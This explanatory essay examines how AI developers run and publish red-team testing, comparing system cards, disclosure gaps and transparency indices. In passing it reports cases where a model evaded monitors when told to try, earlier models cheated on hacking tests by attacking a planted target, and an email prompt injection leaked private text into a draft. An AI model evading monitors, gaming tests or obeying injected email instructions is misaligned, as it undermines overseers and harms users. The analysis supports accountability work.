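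Supporters of mandatory testing answer that voluntary testing suffers when companies race to release models. Less than a year after OpenAI signed the 2023 pledges, it squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into one week, and testers later reported getting only days for work that used to get months. Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause even if rivals did not, partly because less careful rivals might pull ahead. New York's legislators found that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all developers provided consistent and sufficient information. A law can help because it also applies to competitors.

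Voluntary restraint sometimes works. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra without any known legal order. California's law and the European duty were both in effect during the Hugging Face break-in in July, but they didn't prevent it, though the Commission couldn't yet impose fines. The break-in is weak evidence against regulation, because neither law set detailed rules for containing a dangerous test.

Competition can also weaken rules before they take effect. New York reduced developers' duties under its law after pressure from the technology industry, according to Andrews, writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that a draft of Trump's June order gave the government 90 days to review powerful models, but the signed version cut this to 30 after industry objections.

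There is no good before-and-after study of how these laws affect red teaming, and most of them are too new for one. The evidence that competition cuts into voluntary testing is stronger than the evidence that legal requirements lead to box-ticking. The first includes specific cases at leading AI developers, while the second comes mainly from other industries and from the wording of the rules. The risk of box-ticking is still a good reason to regulate the conditions of testing more than its methods. A regulator can check whether testers had 20 working days, a version of the model without safeguards and the freedom to report what they found, and still let them choose their attacks. The Code already sets some of these conditions, and an audit like the one in Illinois could check whether companies meet them.

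## What do published accounts reveal, and what do they leave out?

Regulators can sometimes demand a developer's test records, but customers, researchers and journalists have to rely on what people choose to publish, and those people usually care how the testing looks.

### Who writes the accounts

| Kind of account | What the writer is in a position to know | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Everything the company tested, including versions nobody else saw | The company publishes it with a launch, when it wants people to trust the model |
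| Company research paper | How one method works, often in enough detail for others to try it | Staff write up methods that worked more often than ones that failed |
| Outside tester's report | Whatever the tester's access allowed | The tester may hope for another invitation, and the company may ask for cuts |
| Incident review | The logs, and who knew what at the time | The company may face lawsuits and wants its repairs to look sufficient |
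| Tester's memoir | What instructions testers got and whether anyone answered them | It is one person's memory, sometimes after a quarrel |
| Journalism | Deadlines, disputes and other things the company didn't announce | Unhappy employees are more likely to talk, and conflict makes a better story |

At least two published accounts describe the testing of GPT-4. OpenAI's technical report describes the experts the company recruited and the biases introduced by its choice of experts. Nathan Labenz, who tested an early version in 2022, gave a less flattering account a year later. Labenz said that testers got little guidance, that many barely took part, and that OpenAI dropped Labenz from the programme after a board member heard these concerns. Labenz also said that OpenAI turned out to have been doing more safety work than it had told the testers about. An outside tester could see how OpenAI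 treated its testers but could not judge how well it tested the model overall.

Statements that go against the writer's interest deserve extra weight. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the alarming results don't describe the public product. The institute also disclosed that a setup error had given the models extra starting access. The report is easier to trust because it includes these facts even though they make its findings less dramatic.

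### The latest system cards compared

The comparison below covers three models from September and October 2026. It draws on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The last row comes from the companies' safety frameworks.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
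| Who tested | Anthropic staff, and outsiders on the ability to do AI research | OpenAI staff, automated attackers, four private red-teaming firms, SecureBio, Gray Swan, UK AISI and Apollo Research | Google staff, and outsiders on weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation |
| Version, access and effort | Tests of the model as an agent left out the extra safeguards used in production; one test used a version with reduced safety training | The four firms attacked the model with its safeguards on and could see which stage blocked them; staff could also read the model's reasoning | Separate sections explain how testers tried to bring out the model's full abilities |
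| What they found | No critical-severity jailbreak, but the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests among the agents compared | No qualifying jailbreak by the four firms; OpenAI's own searches found new ones that gave help with developing software exploits | No significant end-to-end speed-up of AI research, though models now automate parts of it |
| Repairs and safeguards | A temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks | Measures against the new jailbreaks, and monitoring whenever the model uses tools | Safety training, safeguards during use, monitoring after launch and a trusted-access programme |
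| What stayed open | Filters still block too many harmless requests | The model can sometimes evade monitors when testers tell it to try | Google discusses evaluation awareness, and the assumptions behind its assessment of losing control |
| Who decides on release | Executives, under the Responsible Scaling Policy | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers, under the Frontier Safety Framework |

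The time spent on red teaming is the hardest detail to determine. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red teaming used 200,000 hours on chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, or 1,000 of them running for a little over eight days. That figure excludes the computing power the attackers used. OpenAI's account of the four firms omits their names and the hours they worked, so a reader can't tell whether they found nothing because the safeguards held or because they had only a few days.

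OpenAI counted a method as a jailbreak only if it unlocked behaviour that the company's policies forbid without making the model much worse at the task. For cybersecurity, OpenAI measured this on a benchmark of software exploits. A method that got partial help, or made the model less capable, might not qualify but could still be useful to a criminal. OpenAI's own staff, with better access, did find new jailbreaks. The company says it has put measures in place against them and is still testing those measures, but its account of this work gives no success rate for attacks with the measures in place.

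Some of the card's comparisons with older models also need careful reading. Astra refused 97.3% of one set of high-risk biology prompts, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. OpenAI explains that it had attacking models write these prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so the older model was bound to do badly. The announcement *Path to Astra* reports a similar rise in cybersecurity refusals, from 59% to 91.5%. Astra is probably much more resistant than its predecessor, but these prompts exaggerate the gap.

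The biology results from SecureBio are more informative because they also cover harmless requests. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it answered only 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. A developer that published only the refusal figures could look good by making its model refuse nearly everything.

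### Cards that change

OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3 and revised it several times that month. On September 9, it added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. It also clarified which alignment tests it had built after training, and removed a chart comparing models. On September 22, it corrected some health scores after finding a misconfigured test.

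The clarification about training affects how much some of the best results show. In one test, the model works on hard hacking problems where it could cheat by attacking a planted target. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 59.6% of cases, and Astra never did. If Astra had been trained on similar opportunities to cheat, its perfect score would be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. OpenAI deserves credit for keeping a public log of its changes, though anyone who read the card only at launch missed the cautions added later.

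Anthropic spreads its evidence over several documents. The Opus 5.5 card rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and refers readers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. According to the outline in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the card for Fable 5.2, released in November, presents the model's alignment risk as a change from an earlier assessment. This avoids repetition, but readers have to check that the older argument still applies to the newer model.

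The length of a published account is a poor measure of openness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, skips much of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) because many of its contents need to be there in case something goes wrong but look as anyone would expect. Unfavourable results are a better sign of openness, because they don't help to sell the model. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations, and OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

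### Late, thin and missing reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, Google's term for a short system card. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the company had promised to disclose its models' abilities and limitations and to be transparent about its risk assessments. On April 2, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but Google still hadn't published it a week later.

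Google published a six-page model card on April 16, about three weeks after the release. Fortune reported that an AI governance expert called it meagre and worrisome. The testing behind it may have been thorough, but people were already using the model while nobody outside Google could check. Google has since become much more forthcoming. Its report on Gemini 4 Argon is more than ninety pages long, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) is a shorter introduction to the same work.

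Other developers had similar gaps that spring. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's, and experts criticised it too. OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1 because it considered the model "not a frontier model". But less capable models can also do harm, and this reasoning lets the developer decide which models need a report. OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.4 didn't cover the more capable Pro version, so customers who paid for that version got less information about its safety.

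xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated August 20, followed six weeks later. It divides the main risks into malicious use and loss of control, and refers to the company's risk management framework. That gives readers the outline of a policy, but by then customers had been using the model for six weeks. xAI has released newer models since, so the card is better evidence of its habits in 2025 than of its testing now.

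Even a report published promptly may not apply to every product. One expert warned Fortune that versions of a model adapted for a purpose such as coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the base model. The company behind the email assistant should ask whether the model card covers the exact version it bought.

### What studies of disclosure have found

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues compared public accounts of red-teaming exercises. They found that the exercises differed in their purpose, which was often vague, and in what they tested, what resources they had, and how the results affected decisions. They warned that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater". Developers publish far more now, so the survey is a starting point for comparison and not a description of current practice.

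The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, has since graded individual companies. Its *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records how much each developer disclosed about particular tests. On biological and chemical risks, Anthropic reported more than ten evaluations of Claude Opus 4, with human and AI results for comparison. Google's disclosure for Gemini 2.5 Pro was moderately detailed, and DeepSeek reported nothing for R1.

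A panel of experts graded nine companies in several areas for the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Three companies got B- or better for information sharing, which was judged on ten indicators, and the other six got D+ or worse. Grades for risk assessment were lower, with a best grade of C+ and four Fs. The leading companies therefore seem to be better at reporting their testing than at doing enough of it, at least in the panel's view. The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with a variety of outside testers.

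eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic ranked first in the index with 2.66 on a scale where 4.0 is an A, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades depend on the panel's judgement and combine testing with governance and other matters, so they don't show that any particular model is safe. A company can also be open about its safety work while doing less of it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the same reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

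The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores companies out of 100 on a wider range of subjects, such as training data, computing power and the effects of their products. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. New questions and newly added companies may explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index is a weak guide to red teaming, because a company could publish excellent information about its training data and very little about its tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that work on responsible AI is growing, but more slowly than use of the technology.

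A developer can disclose a lot about its testing without the evidence supporting its conclusion. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often reported strong scores on dangerous tasks without explaining why those scores meant the model was safe. The companies also gave too little information for outsiders to judge how hard testers had tried to bring out the model's abilities.

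*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* takes a similar approach to eight documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, the earliest being the GPT-4 system card. The essay examines whether an outsider can follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, then to the safeguards and the residual risk. A document that omits a step may still be candid and useful, but readers have to accept the company's judgement for that step. The Astra card's account of jailbreaks is fairly easy to follow up to the repair, but not beyond it, because it gives no results from the retest.

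The argument about misalignment in Anthropic's August risk report rests on eight numbered claims, one of which is that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. The report also has a section on how the argument could be wrong, for instance if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This lets critics challenge specific claims instead of a general assurance.

Independent tests can fill some of the gaps in the companies' reports. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get four models to assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI attacked all four under identical conditions. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but it broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimated costs differed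 more than a hundredfold. Readers could not have worked out that difference from system cards, because each company reports its own attacks.

### Good and bad reasons for silence

Developers have to keep a working attack secret until engineers fix the flaw, and they may have to keep accurate advice on making a weapon secret for decades. A transcript may contain a customer's private messages, and some testers don't want their names linked to work on child abuse or terrorism. Trade secrets can also be a fair reason to leave out how a model works, but they are a weaker reason to leave out how it failed.

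Embarrassment is a bad reason for a company to leave a fault out of its published account. Fear of lawsuits is harder to dismiss, but staying quiet for that reason still leaves customers unable to protect themselves.

A reader usually can't see the missing material but can still look for signs of why it is missing:

- A secret kept for safety should be about something an attacker could use. The number of testers, the hours they worked, the version they tested and the name of the person who approved the release hardly ever qualify.
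- The company should state what kind of material it removed and why, and ideally have someone independent read the full version. METR did this for Anthropic's risk report in early 2026.
- Secrecy about a software flaw should normally end soon after the repair. If the company still won't describe the flaw a year later, it needs a new reason.
- Security concerns should affect good and bad results alike. If a company publishes a detailed success rate for the attacks it stopped and only a vague sentence about those it didn't, embarrassment is the likelier explanation.

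None of these signs is conclusive. A company might leave out testers' hours because nobody thought to record them, which would be poor management more than concealment. Asking the company is the easiest way to find out, and a refusal to explain is also informative.

### What a report should contain

CSET warns that red-teaming results are only a snapshot. If so, a report is of little use unless it states the test conditions. The 2024 question bank by Feffer and colleagues covers reporting as well as planning. After an exercise, organisers should be able to say what resources it used, how well it met its criteria, what they will do about the flaws and who will see the results.

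STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, covers tests of chemical and biological risks in more detail. They developed it with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Developers who follow it explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they brought out the model's abilities, how people perform on the same task, and how the results led to the conclusion. Following a standard like this would have addressed many of Stein-Perlman's objections. But it best suits tests with a fixed set of tasks. For an open-ended exercise, developers also need to explain how the testers chose and changed their attacks.

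A common format can't guarantee useful answers, but it makes omissions easier to spot. These questions cover most of what a reader needs to ask about a claim based on red teaming:

1. What exactly did people test, and is it the version that customers or staff now use?
2. Who were the testers, who paid them, and who could change their report?
3. How many hours or attempts did they have, and how varied were the attacks?
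4. Were the safeguards on or off, and what could the testers see that an ordinary attacker couldn't?
5. What counted as a failure, who or what did the grading, and did the company decide this beforehand?
6. What did the testers find, and did anyone independent repeat the attack after the repair?
7. What did the company leave untested or unpublished, and why?
8. Who accepted the residual risk, and what evidence would change that decision?

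The company selling the email assistant could answer nearly all of them in a paragraph:

> Four employees attacked the assistant for two weeks, using test mailboxes, with its filters and approval screen on. In 3 of 20 attempts, a stranger's email made it copy private text into a draft. Engineers changed how it selects text for replies. A tester who hadn't worked on the repair then made 300 varied attempts on the release version and saw no leaks, though the company still can't rule out a leak rate of up to 1% for similar emails. It hasn't yet studied whether customers read the approval screen. The chief security officer approved the launch and will review the decision if the assistant becomes able to open attachments.

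This would help a scammer very little, but it could help a customer decide whether to connect a mailbox full of medical or legal letters. It would also commit the company to facts that an employee or auditor could later check, which may be why companies so often prefer to say that they tested a product extensively.
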